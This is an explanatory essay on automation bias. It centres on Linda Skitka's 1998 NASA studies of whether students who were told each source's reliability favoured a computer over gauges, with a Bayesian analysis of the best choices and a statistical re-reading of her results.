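# Do people over-rely on automated advice when they know how reliable it is?

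## What is automation bias, and why test it with stated reliability?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. The advice may come from a flight computer, a hospital's prescribing software or a chatbot. In each case, the machine gathers and interprets information, then recommends a conclusion or an action that a person can accept or reject. Researchers began studying the subject under this name in the 1990s, as computers took over more of the work in airliner cockpits, and have since studied it in medicine, military command and the use of AI systems.

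The psychologist Linda Skitka, in *Automation* (1998), her final report to NASA, divided the errors that result from automation bias into two kinds. An omission error is missing an event because the automated aid did not report it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, give the example of a pilot on autopilot who lets the aircraft drift off its planned altitude because no alert has sounded, even though the altimeter clearly shows the drift. A commission error is following a wrong automated instruction even though better information contradicts it or was available to check. Their example comes from a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and two colleagues, in which an electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots using the electronic checklist did so, compared with a quarter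 of those using a traditional one.

Definitions of automation bias vary, and some include an explanation for it. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and their co-authors described automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental short cut. By that definition, the person has not checked other information carefully. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a definition now current in AI policy, in which people favour a system's output "even in the face of contradictory information". This suggests that they have seen the contrary evidence. A plainer definition is reliance beyond what the system's accuracy warrants, which leaves open the cause that Skitka's experiments were meant to find.

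### When reliance becomes a bias

Following a machine is not wrong in itself. Automated aids are mostly right, and in Skitka's own simulator work, students who had an aid did somewhat better overall than those who had none. Jovchevski and colleagues, who are otherwise highly critical of the habit, accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at a task they cannot verify, or could verify only by taking unreasonably long. They also cite the philosopher Thomas Kelly's account of bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. Pilots who follow a good computer and have an accident on the one day it fails may simply have been unlucky. To call them biased on this account, a critic has to show that another policy would have served them better given the information they had, and that their departures from it consistently favour the machine.

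The obvious standard for judging reliance is how often each source is right, but in ordinary work hardly anyone knows this. People estimate a system's accuracy from experience and reputation, and their estimates can be well off. In one of Skitka's experiments, the aid was right 94% of the time, but students who had just spent more than an hour with it estimated about 82% on average. So when someone follows a computer over a gauge that contradicts it, an observer can't tell whether they overrate the computer, underrate the gauge, or have sound beliefs about both but weigh them badly.

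Stated reliability, the percentage of the time a source is said to be correct, avoids this problem because the experimenter gives it to people before they choose. If someone has just read that the computer is correct 50% of the time and the gauges 80%, and still follows the computer, a mistaken estimate of reliability can't explain the choice. Following a computer rated at 90% over gauges rated at 80% is reasonable. If the two ratings are the same, a single choice either way proves nothing, but a lean towards the computer across many people would suggest that they prefer it because it is a computer.

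### Two accounts of the same error

Skitka and Mosier adopted this method because their earlier one had left a question unanswered. Skitka was at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Mosier worked with NASA's Ames Research Center and later at San Francisco State University. NASA funded the work from October 1993 to September 1997. Much of it used a simplified flight task on a desktop computer. Students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button as their aircraft passed points on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. An automated monitoring aid announced these events and recommended the response. A few of its instructions were false, such as a report that a gauge was in the red when it was in its normal range.

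The experimenters had told the students that the gauges and the map were always accurate but the aid was not. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) paraphrased this warning as "Don't trust it completely." The students still followed the aid's false instructions more than half the time.

This set-up did have a benchmark, since the gauges were always right and the computer was sometimes wrong. But that meant following the computer was a mistake whenever the two disagreed, and people had no opportunity to err by trusting the gauges too much. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a student had looked at the gauge, which was on the screen the whole time, between getting the computer's message and pressing a button.

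Asking people afterwards would not have reliably shown which dials they consulted, because people can misremember what they saw. In a 1998 article on airline pilots flying simulated scenarios, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that the pilots, when describing how they had reached their decisions, were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present.

That left two explanations. On the failure-to-check account, people make commission errors because they act on the automated message without looking at other information, such as the gauge. Skitka called this a "short-circuited analysis". On the discounting account, people see the other information but give it too little weight because it is not automated. Both lead to the same wrong button press in the simulator.

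The two explanations predict different results when the experimenter shows people both sources, each with its reliability as a percentage. If the bias comes from not checking, it should disappear, because there is nothing left to check. People should then follow whichever source has the higher figure, computer or gauge, and divide about evenly when the figures are equal. If the bias comes from discounting, some of it should remain. People should favour the computer when the figures are equal, and should wrongly choose a less reliable computer more often than a less reliable gauge.

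The cause of these errors affects how easily they can be remedied. If people fail to check, omission and commission errors both come from poor vigilance, which designers and trainers can work on. If discounting had been the cause, Skitka wrote, remedies would have been "very, very difficult if not impossible to construct". Her students showed no overall preference for the computer in any of the three scenarios, and she favored failure to check as the explanation. She called for displays in which the automated message does not draw attention away from the other instruments, and for systems that push operators to consult more than one source before they act.

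The inference is less secure than her conclusions imply. A scenario study can provide evidence against discounting, but it can't show whether people fail to check a gauge, because the text gives them the reading. The percentages make the two sources equally prominent, as Skitka intended, but they also tell people how reliable each source is, which is what discounters are supposed to misjudge. People who would discount an old dial next to a flashing screen might well stop doing so after reading that the dial is correct 80% of the time. The finding is therefore evidence against a belief in the superiority of computers that persists even when people know the figures. It is much weaker evidence about discounting in a cockpit where nobody has supplied the figures.

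Later experiments suggested another cause of commission errors. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system that hid each reading until the participant clicked on it. Recording these clicks measures checking far more directly than a written scenario can. They concluded that commission errors can come from incomplete checking, from active discounting, or from "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people open the contradictory reading but fail to take it in. Skitka's two accounts don't obviously cover this last case. Her scenarios could not have detected it either, because she made sure that every student understood what both sources recommended before choosing, which ruled out both inattentive looking and not looking at all.

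### The vignette method

Skitka took the form of the test from research on judgement, where the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had often used very short stories followed by a question. She reproduced one about two travellers, Mrs. Crane and Mrs. Tees, who are booked on different flights leaving at the same time. Both dawdle for ten minutes at home, get stuck in traffic, and reach the airport half an hour late. Mrs. Crane learns that her flight left on time, while Mrs. Tees learns that hers was delayed and took off three minutes ago. Readers are then asked who feels worse. Many people answer Mrs. Tees, even though both women missed their flights with the same consequence.

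The airport story varies one detail that shouldn't matter and keeps everything else the same. If that detail shifts most people's answers in the same direction, that is a bias. In Skitka's version, the irrelevant detail is whether a recommendation comes from a computer or from gauges, and the percentages are what should matter. Her standard for a right answer is arguably firmer. The airport question asks for a prediction about feelings, and a reader who expects Mrs. Tees to be more upset may be right. Choosing a source with a stated 50% record over one with 80% is harder to defend.

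The format also let her address a flaw in the simulator studies. In those studies, the aid always recommended action, while the gauges usually indicated that none was needed. Students who followed the aid may therefore have simply preferred to act, rather than given special weight to a computer's advice. A written scenario can easily reverse the roles, so that the gauges show an overheating engine while the computer reports no problem.

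This approach is less realistic. The participants were students imagining themselves as a pilot, a driver or the supervisor of a nuclear plant. They didn't have to handle a joystick or risk losing an engine, and checking the gauges took no extra effort because the readings were already on the page. Skitka wanted to see whether the preference for action would recur in more realistic simulations.

Skitka's scenarios compared a computer with gauges and included no human advisers, so the results may not apply to a comparison between a computer and a colleague. A gauge is a human-read source, meaning an instrument that a person reads and interprets without automated advice. A human adviser is someone else who gives a recommendation and has a reputation, perhaps a motive, and a share of the blame if things go wrong. People also have expectations about how human advisers compare with machines. Jovchevski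 and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which most participants expected an automated aid to outperform a human one by a wide margin, before they had seen either at work.

### The 1998 report and its publication

The NASA report describes five studies. The first two used the flight simulator: one compared 80 students working with and without the automated aid, and the other, with 144 students, compared people working alone with crews of two. The other three are the scenario studies, set in an aircraft (70 students), a car (69) and a nuclear power plant (61). The numbering can be confusing because the report groups all three scenarios under the heading "Study 3" and then calls the aircraft scenario "Study 1" of that series.

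Both simulator studies later appeared in journals. "Does automation bias decision-making?" (1999), the article that Aviation Today described, has the same 80 students and the same instructions as the first study. The crew study matches a 2000 article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, whose abstract gives the same results. Training about the two errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and a second crew member made no difference.

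The scenario studies seem never to have appeared in print. Skitka's curriculum vitae lists five journal articles on automation bias between 1998 and 2001, but none of the titles suggests that the article covers the scenarios. The closest match is a 1999 conference talk by Skitka and Mosier, "Exploring automation bias in multiple environments", which might have covered the aircraft, car and power plant scenarios, or different simulators. The library catalogue's abstract for *Automation* describes only the first simulator study.

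This may be why the verdict on the two accounts did not spread widely. In the passage that Manzey and colleagues quote, the 1999 journal article still gives two alternative causes of commission errors, failing to seek out other information and discounting it, and leaves open which is correct.

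## What is the best choice when two sources disagree?

The aircraft emergency is the easiest to analyse of the three situations Skitka described to her students. A pilot hears a bang, smells smoke and finds the plane hard to handle. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire and recommends turning it off. The gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The plane has only these two engines, and the pilot has to turn one off. The pilot knows how often the computer and the gauges are each correct.

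Suppose one of a plane's two engines has failed, and the pilot has a computer that identifies the failed engine correctly 90% of the time and gauges that do so 80% of the time. Assume that the two engines were equally likely to fail, that each source is as accurate about one engine as about the other, and that the sources make their mistakes independently. In 100 such emergencies, the sources agree in 74, with both right in 72 and both wrong in 2. They disagree in the other 26, and the computer is right in 18 of those and the gauges in 8. A pilot who sees them disagree should therefore put the chance that the computer is right at 18 in 26, or 69%.

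Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer for any pair of figures. If the computer's reliability is a and the gauges' reliability is g, the probability that the computer is right when they disagree is

a(1 − g) / [a(1 − g) + g(1 − a)]

Here a(1 − g) is the chance that the computer is right and the gauges are wrong, and g(1 − a) is the chance of the reverse. If the computer is right 90% of the time and the gauges 50%, the computer has a 90% chance of being right when they disagree. On a question with two possible answers, gauges that are right half the time are no better than a coin toss, so the pilot can ignore them. When the computer and the gauges are equally reliable, the chance is always 50%.

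The computer is more likely to be right when a(1 − g) > g(1 − a), which simplifies to a > g. The best policy in this scenario is therefore the maximise-reliability rule, which is to follow whichever source has the higher stated reliability. In an equal-reliability choice, neither answer is better.

Raising the stakes doesn't change the best choice. Skitka varied the risk by placing the nearest airport close by or far away. Turning off the wrong engine is worse when the airport is far away, but equally bad whichever engine it is. If the harm from a mistake is K, the expected harm is 0.31K when following the 90% computer over the 80% gauges and 0.69K when following the gauges. Tripling K triples both. A pilot far from an airport would have more reason to look for further evidence, but the scenario only allowed a choice between the two engines.

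Following the most reliable source is a less dependable rule when there are more than two. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) describes the best way to combine the votes of independent experts whose accuracy is known, which Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982. Each vote is weighted by the logarithm of the odds that the expert is right, and the side with the larger total wins. The more reliable of two voters therefore always wins, but in a larger group the weaker voters can affect the outcome. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) gives a five-member example in which counting the less competent members' votes works better than following the best member, because they can break the tie when the two strongest disagree.

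The scenarios mention several gauges but give a single reliability figure for all of them. If each gauge were 80% reliable on its own, two independent gauges that both contradicted a 90% reliable computer would be right 64% of the time. The natural reading is that the figure covers the gauges as a group, in which case the two-source formula applies.

### When one option is to do nothing

In the car and nuclear plant scenarios, one source reports a fault and the other shows none. The person can either act, by stopping the car or shutting down the reactor, or carry on. The two possible mistakes are no longer equally harmful. Let C be the harm from acting needlessly, L the harm from missing a fault, and p the probability of a fault. Acting is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, that is, when p is greater than C/(C + L).

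Suppose a computer that is 80% reliable reports a fault, while gauges that are 90% reliable read normal. If the probability of a fault was 50% beforehand, it is now 31%. Under the maximise-reliability rule, the driver would trust the gauges and carry on. But stopping is the right choice if a ruined engine is more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless stop, so a driver who thinks it is three times as bad should follow the less reliable computer and pull over.

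A 50% chance of a fault is implausibly high for a new luxury car, let alone a reactor. If the probability of a fault was 10% before the conflicting reports, it is just under 5% after them, and acting is the better choice only if a missed fault is more than 20.25 times as bad as a needless stop. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of figures, with this threshold listed as the "break-even ratio".

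| Reliability of source reporting a fault | Reliability of source showing none | Probability of a fault, if 50% beforehand | Break-even ratio | Probability of a fault, if 10% beforehand | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 69% | 0.44 | 20% | 4 |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 1 | 10% | 9 |
| 80% | 90% | 31% | 2.25 | 5% | 20.25 |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 9 | 1% | 81 |

The first row shows that the maximise-reliability rule can fail even when both mistakes are equally bad. Suppose the chance of a fault is 10% beforehand. If the 90% source then reports a fault and the 80% source reports none, the chance of a fault is still only 20%. Someone who wanted to be right as often as possible would carry on, siding with the less reliable source.

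In Skitka's car scenario, an unsafe neighbourhood made stopping more dangerous, which raises C. In the power plant scenario, the threat of a radioactive release made a missed fault worse, which raises L. An emergency shutdown would cut off electricity to thousands of residents for hours. If a supervisor considers a release more than 20.25 times as bad as that outage, shutting down is correct for every pair of figures used in that scenario (80% and 90%), even if the chance of a fault beforehand was only 10%. A student who always shut down the reactor would give the same answers whether they weighed the costs sensibly or had an action preference, a tendency to follow whichever source recommends doing something.

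Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can attribute poor choices to bias only if they give participants the information a rational agent would need to find the best choice. That means telling participants how likely each state of the world is, how the evidence relates to it, and how the researchers will score their answers. Hullman and colleagues found that only 10 of 39 studies that reported flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

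The aircraft scenario meets that standard fairly well. It doesn't state the prior probabilities or the costs, but nothing in the story favours one engine over the other, so a reader can reasonably treat both as equal for the two engines. The car and power plant scenarios lack this symmetry. They describe the costs in words but not their relative size, and they don't indicate how common faults are, so choosing the less reliable source in those scenarios is not in itself an error.

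### What "correct 80% of the time" leaves out

The students read that a source "was known to be correct" a certain percentage of the time. That is enough for choosing between two engines, but for deciding whether there is a fault at all it is ambiguous. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, distinguish three kinds of figure that researchers have given to users of automated aids:

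- The overall success rate is the share of all cases, with and without a fault, in which the aid is right.
- The hit rate is the share of real faults that the aid reports, and the correct rejection rate is the share of fault-free cases in which it stays silent.
- The predictive values are the share of its alarms that are true and the share of its silences that are justified.

The same device can score very differently on different measures of accuracy. In one experiment, a simulated threat detector made 50 judgements, with 13 hits, 2 misses, 11 false alarms and 24 correct rejections. It was right 74% of the time overall. It caught 87% of the threats and stayed silent in 69% of the safe cases. Its alarms were right 54% of the time and its silences 92%. A manufacturer could honestly quote any of these figures as the detector's accuracy. The choice of figure also affected users. Among 60 participants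 who also had a tracking task, those given the hit and correct rejection rates had lower combined scores than those given either the overall accuracy or the rates at which alarms and silences were right.

The gap between a hit rate and a predictive value depends on the base rate, or how common the event is. Du and colleagues describe an airport scanner that recognises 95% of threats and correctly clears 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of its alarms are true, because the 5% of harmless bags it wrongly flags far outnumber the real threats. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used this effect to design their experiments. Their alarm always caught 80% of critical events and went off falsely in 40% of the other cases. They could make anywhere from 10% to 90% of its alarms true by changing only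 how often critical events occurred.

Interpreting the reliability percentages differently can reverse the best choice. In the earlier case, an 80% reliable computer reports a fault, 90% reliable gauges read normal, and the chance of a fault beforehand is 10%. If both percentages describe hit and correct rejection rates, the probability of a fault is about 5%. If both are predictive values, there is no fault in 90% of the cases where the gauges read normal. That is the same as the rate across all cases, so the normal reading provides no new information, and the probability of a fault is the computer's 80%.

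A single accuracy percentage also doesn't show the balance between misses and false alarms. As *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (2026) explains, most warning systems use a threshold to turn a continuous signal into a yes or no, and lowering the threshold reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms. For example, if faults are present half the time, two computers can each be right in 80% of cases but make different errors. One catches 95% of faults and raises a false alarm on 35% of sound engines, while the other catches 65% of faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound engines. If gauges that are right 90% of the time read normal, the chance of a fault is 23% when the first computer gives a warning and 59% when the second does. The second computer's warning is therefore more likely to be right than the gauges, even though the computer is less accurate overall.

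The sources may also share causes of error. A car's computer and its temperature gauge might use the same sensor, so both would be wrong if it failed. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* calls independence the only truly restrictive assumption behind its formula. With two engines and two sources, though, the maximise-reliability rule doesn't require independence. Over 100 emergencies, a computer that is 90% reliable is right ten more times than gauges that are 80% reliable, however much their mistakes overlap. Cases in which both are right add equally to each total, so the computer must be right in ten more of the disagreements than the gauges are. Overlap does change how often the computer is right when the two disagree. If the gauges were never right when the computer was wrong, the computer would be right in every disagreement, instead of the 69% expected when errors are independent.

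Overlap matters more when the decision depends on costs. If an 80% computer is right only when the 90% gauges are also right, then any fault it reports that the gauges do not show is a false alarm, and no value of L would justify acting on it. The scenarios did not specify whether the computer and gauges shared any equipment.

### Following a source in proportion to its reliability

A person can understand the percentages and still use them badly. One way is probability matching, which means following a source in proportion to how likely it is to be right, instead of always following the one that is more likely to be right. Barlow, Doan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Probability matching and statistical naïveté*, using a spinner with seven green sections and three purple ones. Someone who always guesses green will be right 7 times in 10 on average. Someone who matches, guessing green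 seven times and purple three times, will be right only 5.8 times, because most of the purple guesses fall on spins that come up green.

In the aircraft example, the computer is right 90% of the time and the gauges 80%. When they disagree, the computer is right 69% of the time. A pilot who matches these odds, following the computer in 69% of disagreements and the gauges in the other 31%, will be right 0.69² + 0.31² of the time, or 57%. That is 12 percentage points worse than always following the computer. The largest possible loss from matching with two options is 12.5 points, which occurs when the better option is right 75% of the time. Over all 100 emergencies, matching leads to about three extra mistakes, because the computer and gauges agree in most of them.

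Many people do not notice that matching leads to fewer correct guesses. In the first spinner experiment, Barlow and colleagues classed 43% of 226 participants as matchers. On average, these people expected about 5.9 correct guesses from matching and 6.0 from always choosing green. Those who always chose green expected 5.2 from matching and 6.9 from always choosing green.

Matching is still not the best choice when one kind of error is worse than the other. The difference can make it best to answer every alarm even when most are false, or to ignore every alarm even when most are true. But if nothing distinguishes one alarm from the next, the best response is the same for all of them. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, make a similar point about people who weigh up an aid's advice before accepting it. In their example, the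 aid is right 70% of the time and the user, working alone, 60%. The user accepts half of the advice, without being able to tell good from bad. After rejecting the rest, the user has less time to solve the problem and is right only 40% of the time. The combined accuracy is 55%, worse than always accepting the advice or always ignoring it.

Being selective helps only if the user can tell when the aid is likely to be wrong, and a modest ability to do this may not be enough. If the user accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, accuracy rises to 66%, which is still below the 70% from accepting everything. A user with much sharper judgement, who accepts 90% of the good advice and 10% of the bad, reaches 68% even with an aid that is right only 55% of the time, which is better than either alone.

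Research on alarms suggests that matching is common, although its extent is uncertain. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time while they worked on another task. About 90% matched their response rate to the proportion of true alarms, and about 10% responded to every alarm or to none.

Manzey and colleagues found much less matching in their first experiment. After a training session with feedback, they told 56 students exactly how often the alarm was right and wrong. Students could not check an alarm, and they gained two points for a correct response and lost two for a wrong one. The best policy was therefore to answer every alarm if more than half were true and none if fewer than half were. Of the 56 students, 35 responded in the same way to at least 90% of the alarms, although the average response rate rose with the proportion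 of true alarms, as it would if students were matching. Among students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored nearly all of them, 3 answered nearly all, and 16 used a mixture.

In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang found the same difference between the group average and individual behaviour when participants could check the aid. Over 100 trials, the average rate of following the aid without checking moved towards the aid's accuracy. But by the last 25 trials, 31 of the 41 participants had settled into following either more than 90% or fewer than 10% of the alarms without checking.

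Averages can also mislead in the scenario studies. If 70% of the choices favour the more reliable source, most students could always be following it, or all of them could be following it most of the time. Each student in the aircraft study saw each pair of percentages only twice, once with the airport near and once with it far away, so the answers can hardly show whether an individual was matching.

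How often people sided with the computer is also a poor measure of how well they used the figures. In the aircraft study's 18 choices, the computer had the higher figure in six, the gauges in six, and the two were equal in six. A student who always followed the more reliable source, and tossed a coin when they were equal, would side with the computer about half the time, as would a student who ignored the percentages and tossed a coin every time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI, and compares the person's score with that of a rational decision-maker who follows it equally often. This separates relying on the AI too much or too little from relying on it on the wrong occasions.

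## Did people favour the computer over the gauges in the aircraft experiment?

On average, they did not. The 70 students in Skitka's aircraft study sided with the computer in about half of their choices, and the percentages strongly affected which source they followed. Individual students differed a good deal, though, and Skitka concluded that some systematically preferred the computer and others the gauges. However, the design of the experiment suggests that these preferences mattered mainly when the two percentages were equal.

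The students, who took part for course credit, imagined flying an ordinary commercial aircraft with gauges and an on-board computer called a Flight Management System. Skitka based the emergency on the simulated engine shutdown in Mosier, Palmer and Degani's *Electronic Checklists* (1992), which concluded that more automatic checklists discourage crews from gathering information. In the written version, the computer indicated a fault in engine 1, while the gauges indicated one in engine 2.

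Only three details of the story changed from question to question. The computer and the gauges were each correct 50%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the nearest airport was close by or far away. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, and for each one students were asked which engine to turn off. Skitka scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, then averaged each student's 18 scores. A student who followed each source nine times would score 0, and one who followed the computer 12 times would score 0.33.

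Her report gives the highest reliability figure as 99% in the introduction to the scenario studies and the description of the statistical analysis, but as 90% in the method section and the discussion of the results. The lower figure is more likely, because the method section describes what the students read. The discrepancy doesn't change which source is better in any question, only by how much. If the computer disagreed with gauges that were 80% reliable, it would have a 96% chance of being right if it were 99% reliable, and a 69% chance if it were 90% reliable.

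### How closely students followed the percentages

The table shows which source the maximise-reliability rule favours for each pair of figures. Each pair appeared twice, once for each airport distance.

| | Gauges 50% | Gauges 80% | Gauges 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computer 50%** | Tie | Gauges | Gauges |
| **Computer 80%** | Computer | Tie | Gauges |
| **Computer 90%** | Computer | Computer | Tie |

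Students' choices followed this pattern. Skitka reported the effects as F ratios, which compare the variation linked to a factor with unexplained variation. Chance alone would produce a ratio near 1. The ratio was 87.79 for the computer's reliability and 76.79 for the gauges'. The two also interacted, with a ratio of 10.74, meaning that the effect of one's reliability depended on the other's.

The interaction separates the rule from some cruder ways of choosing. Under the rule, raising the computer's reliability from 80% to 90% makes no difference if the gauges are 50% reliable, since the computer is already the better source. If the gauges are 80% reliable, the increase makes the computer the better source when the two had been equal. Students who looked only at the computer's figure, or only at the gauges', would have produced no interaction. Probability matching would have produced a much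 weaker one, with an F ratio of about 2 if the unexplained variation were the same.

Skitka wrote that "the vast proportion" of students followed the rule when the figures differed, but she gave no percentage. Her published statistics allow a rough estimate. Multiplying the F ratio for the computer's reliability by its two degrees of freedom and its error term of 0.24 gives 42, the amount of variation linked to that factor. If every student had followed the rule perfectly, and the analysis coded each choice as 0 or 1, the amount would have been 93. The square root of 42/93 is 0.67, which corresponds to students following the better source 84% of the time and the worse one 16%. The same calculation for the gauges gives 85%.

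This estimate assumes that students departed from the rule about equally often for every pair of figures. It also assumes that answers were scored 0 or 1, although Skitka described the scores as +1 and −1. With her coding, the published figures would imply that students reversed their answer in more than two thirds of cases when only the airport's distance changed. Students answering at random would have done so in only about half, so the 0-or-1 coding is far more plausible. At a rate of 84%, the average student chose the better source in about 10 of the 12 questions where one source was better.

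### Was there an overall lean towards the computer?

The average score across all students and questions was 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.35 between students. Skitka called this average "statistically equivalent to zero", but failing to find a difference does not establish equivalence. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers who want to show that an effect is absent should decide how large an effect would matter, then test whether the data rule it out. Skitka's overall average would probably pass such a test, because with 70 students the data rule out, at the usual 5% level, an average lean towards the computer of more than about 0.08, which would mean following it in 54% of choices.

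The evidence is weaker for choices between equally reliable sources, where a preference for computers would be easiest to see. The averages for these choices all leaned slightly towards the computer, but none differed significantly from zero. Skitka took this to mean that students were equally likely to follow either source. But if each student always chose the same source in these ties, their six answers would provide no more information than one. At least 44 of the 70 students would then have had to favour the computer for the result to be significant. Even if 60% of people favour the computer in a tie, a study of this size would detect that preference only a little over a third of the time.

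A small preference for the computer would also be hard to attribute to automation. The pilot in the story smells smoke, the computer reports a fire, and the gauges indicate only that an engine is failing. Some students may have favoured the computer because they thought its message fitted the smoke better.

The discounting account also predicts more mistakes in favour of the computer than in favour of the gauges, but the averages don't show this. Students favoured the computer slightly in the tied choices, and the overall average was only 0.01, so the other 12 choices must have averaged no more than about 0.02. When students followed the worse source, they followed the gauges about as often as the computer.

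Individual students could still have been biased. If half had always followed the computer and the other half had always followed the gauges, the average would also have been zero. The strong effects of the two percentages rule out such a split, but a few students may have always followed one source.

The distance to the airport made no difference to the average (F < 0.01), as the benchmark predicts, since distance didn't affect which engine was more likely to have failed. Opposite reactions could also have cancelled out, if some students turned to the computer when the danger was greater and others turned to the gauges, but Skitka's statistics suggest that this was uncommon. By the same reconstruction as before, students changed their answer between the near and far versions of a question only about one time in nine. They may have understood that distance was irrelevant to the choice, or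 simply ignored it. Nobody's life depended on the answer, so the result is poor evidence of how real pilots would respond to greater danger.

### The two peaks in individual scores

The individual averages had two peaks, at −0.33 and +0.33, rather than clustering around zero. Skitka took this as a sign that some people systematically favour automated information and others favour gauges. A score of +0.33 means that someone followed the computer on 12 questions and the gauges on 6, which looks like a substantial preference.

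A student could get exactly this score without ever choosing the less reliable source. Someone who follows the rule perfectly gains six points from the questions where the computer has the higher figure and loses six where the gauges do. The other six questions are ties, so a student who always chooses the computer in a tie finishes with 6/18, or 0.33, while one who always chooses the gauges finishes with −0.33. The next table compares these students with some others.

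| Way of choosing | Times following the computer | Average score | Worse source chosen (out of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher figure, computer in ties | 12 | +0.33 | 0 |
| Higher figure, gauges in ties | 6 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Higher figure, each source in half the ties | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Computer whenever it is at least 80% reliable | 12 | +0.33 | 2 |
| Gauges whenever they are at least 80% reliable | 6 | −0.33 | 2 |
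| Always the computer | 18 | +1 | 6 |

On this reading, many students had a preference but acted on it only in ties, when neither choice was better. The spread of the scores fits this reading reasonably well. If everyone had followed the rule and tossed a coin in each tie, the standard deviation would have been about 0.14. If half had always chosen the computer in ties and half the gauges, it would have been about 0.33, close to the observed 0.35. Students' occasional departures from the rule would also have added to the spread, so the close match could be partly a coincidence.

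The peaks alone can't confirm this explanation, because other ways of choosing produce the same scores. A student who followed the computer whenever it was at least 80% reliable would also score 0.33, while making two mistakes. Such students can't have been typical, because looking at only one of the two figures would not have produced the interaction that Skitka found, but there may have been some. The individual answers would distinguish them from students who were breaking ties, since a tie-breaker at the upper peak would have chosen the computer in all six ties and never when the gauges had the higher figure.

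The same problem arises in research on how people choose between options with several features. Banavar and Bansak (2026), in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, used a statistical model to infer each person's strategy from their choices between immigrants, political candidates or climate policies. They warn that different strategies can predict identical choices, and they also checked their results against response times. Their model classified most simulated participants who chose at random as using a simple counting strategy, so researchers can misidentify a person's strategy even with complete data on that person's choices.

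People often consistently favour one option even when they have no reason to prefer it. Lebovich, Darshan and colleagues (2018), in *Idiosyncratic choice bias in decision tasks naturally emerges from neuronal network dynamics*, asked 100 people whether a vertical line was divided above or below its middle. In 20 of the trials, the line was divided exactly at the middle, so neither answer was right. In those trials, 24% of participants chose "up" significantly more often than chance and another 24% did the same with "down", yet "up" made up 50.5% of all answers. In *Choice-induced inter-trial inhibition is modulated by idiosyncratic choice-consistency*, 28 of 32 participants preferred the same one of two equally rewarded targets in both blocks. These tasks were quick and repetitive, unlike reading about an emergency, but they show that a group can be evenly split overall even when many of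 its members consistently favour one option.

Some students may also have appeared to favour the computer because they chose the first option whenever the figures were equal. In the scenario as Skitka printed it, the computer always indicated a problem with engine 1 and the gauges always indicated a problem with engine 2, and her sample question lists "Turn off the # 1 Engine" first. Swapping the engines for half the students would have distinguished this habit from a preference for the computer.

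The study also did not show that the preferences were stable over time, because each student answered questions about only one scenario in a single session. Banavar and Bansak tested the same people on three political topics and found that most of them changed strategy between topics. In Skitka's car study, which used the same 18 combinations with different students, the scores clustered around zero instead of forming two peaks. That is evidence against a strong general preference for computers or gauges, but the car scenario included the option of doing nothing, so equal percentages did not make its two choices equally good.

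### Personality and the choice of source

Skitka also looked for personality traits that might explain why students differed. After the 18 questions, the students completed two questionnaires, which Tanaka, Fujino and colleagues (2015) describe in *Are ambiguity aversion and ambiguity intolerance identical?* The Revised NEO Personality Inventory has 240 items measuring neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The Need for Closure Scale has 42 items measuring a person's desire for firm answers. Its five subscales cover closed-mindedness, decisiveness, discomfort with ambiguity, and preferences for order and for predictability.

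Of these ten traits, only closed-mindedness was significantly related to following the computer in the aircraft study. The correlation was 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation between students. With 70 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.47. Even if none of the traits had any effect, there would be roughly a 40% chance of at least one significant result, assuming the tests were independent. The correlation would not be significant after a standard correction for ten tests.

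The other two scenario studies used the same questionnaires but did not replicate the link. In the car study, students with greater intolerance of ambiguity followed the computer more often (a correlation of 0.26), and in the power plant study, students with a stronger preference for order did so (0.27). Skitka accepted that no finding about personality held across the scenarios. Thirty tests would produce one or two significant results by chance on average, and three or more about one time in five.

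All three traits come from the Need for Closure Scale, and all three correlations are positive, so people who want firm answers may be slightly more inclined to follow a computer. But Skitka reported no link with the scale's total score, the obvious test of this idea, in any of the studies. Such questionnaires also don't necessarily predict choices that seem closely related. Tanaka and colleagues found that discomfort with ambiguity was unrelated to avoiding lotteries with unknown odds, although they had only 26 participants.

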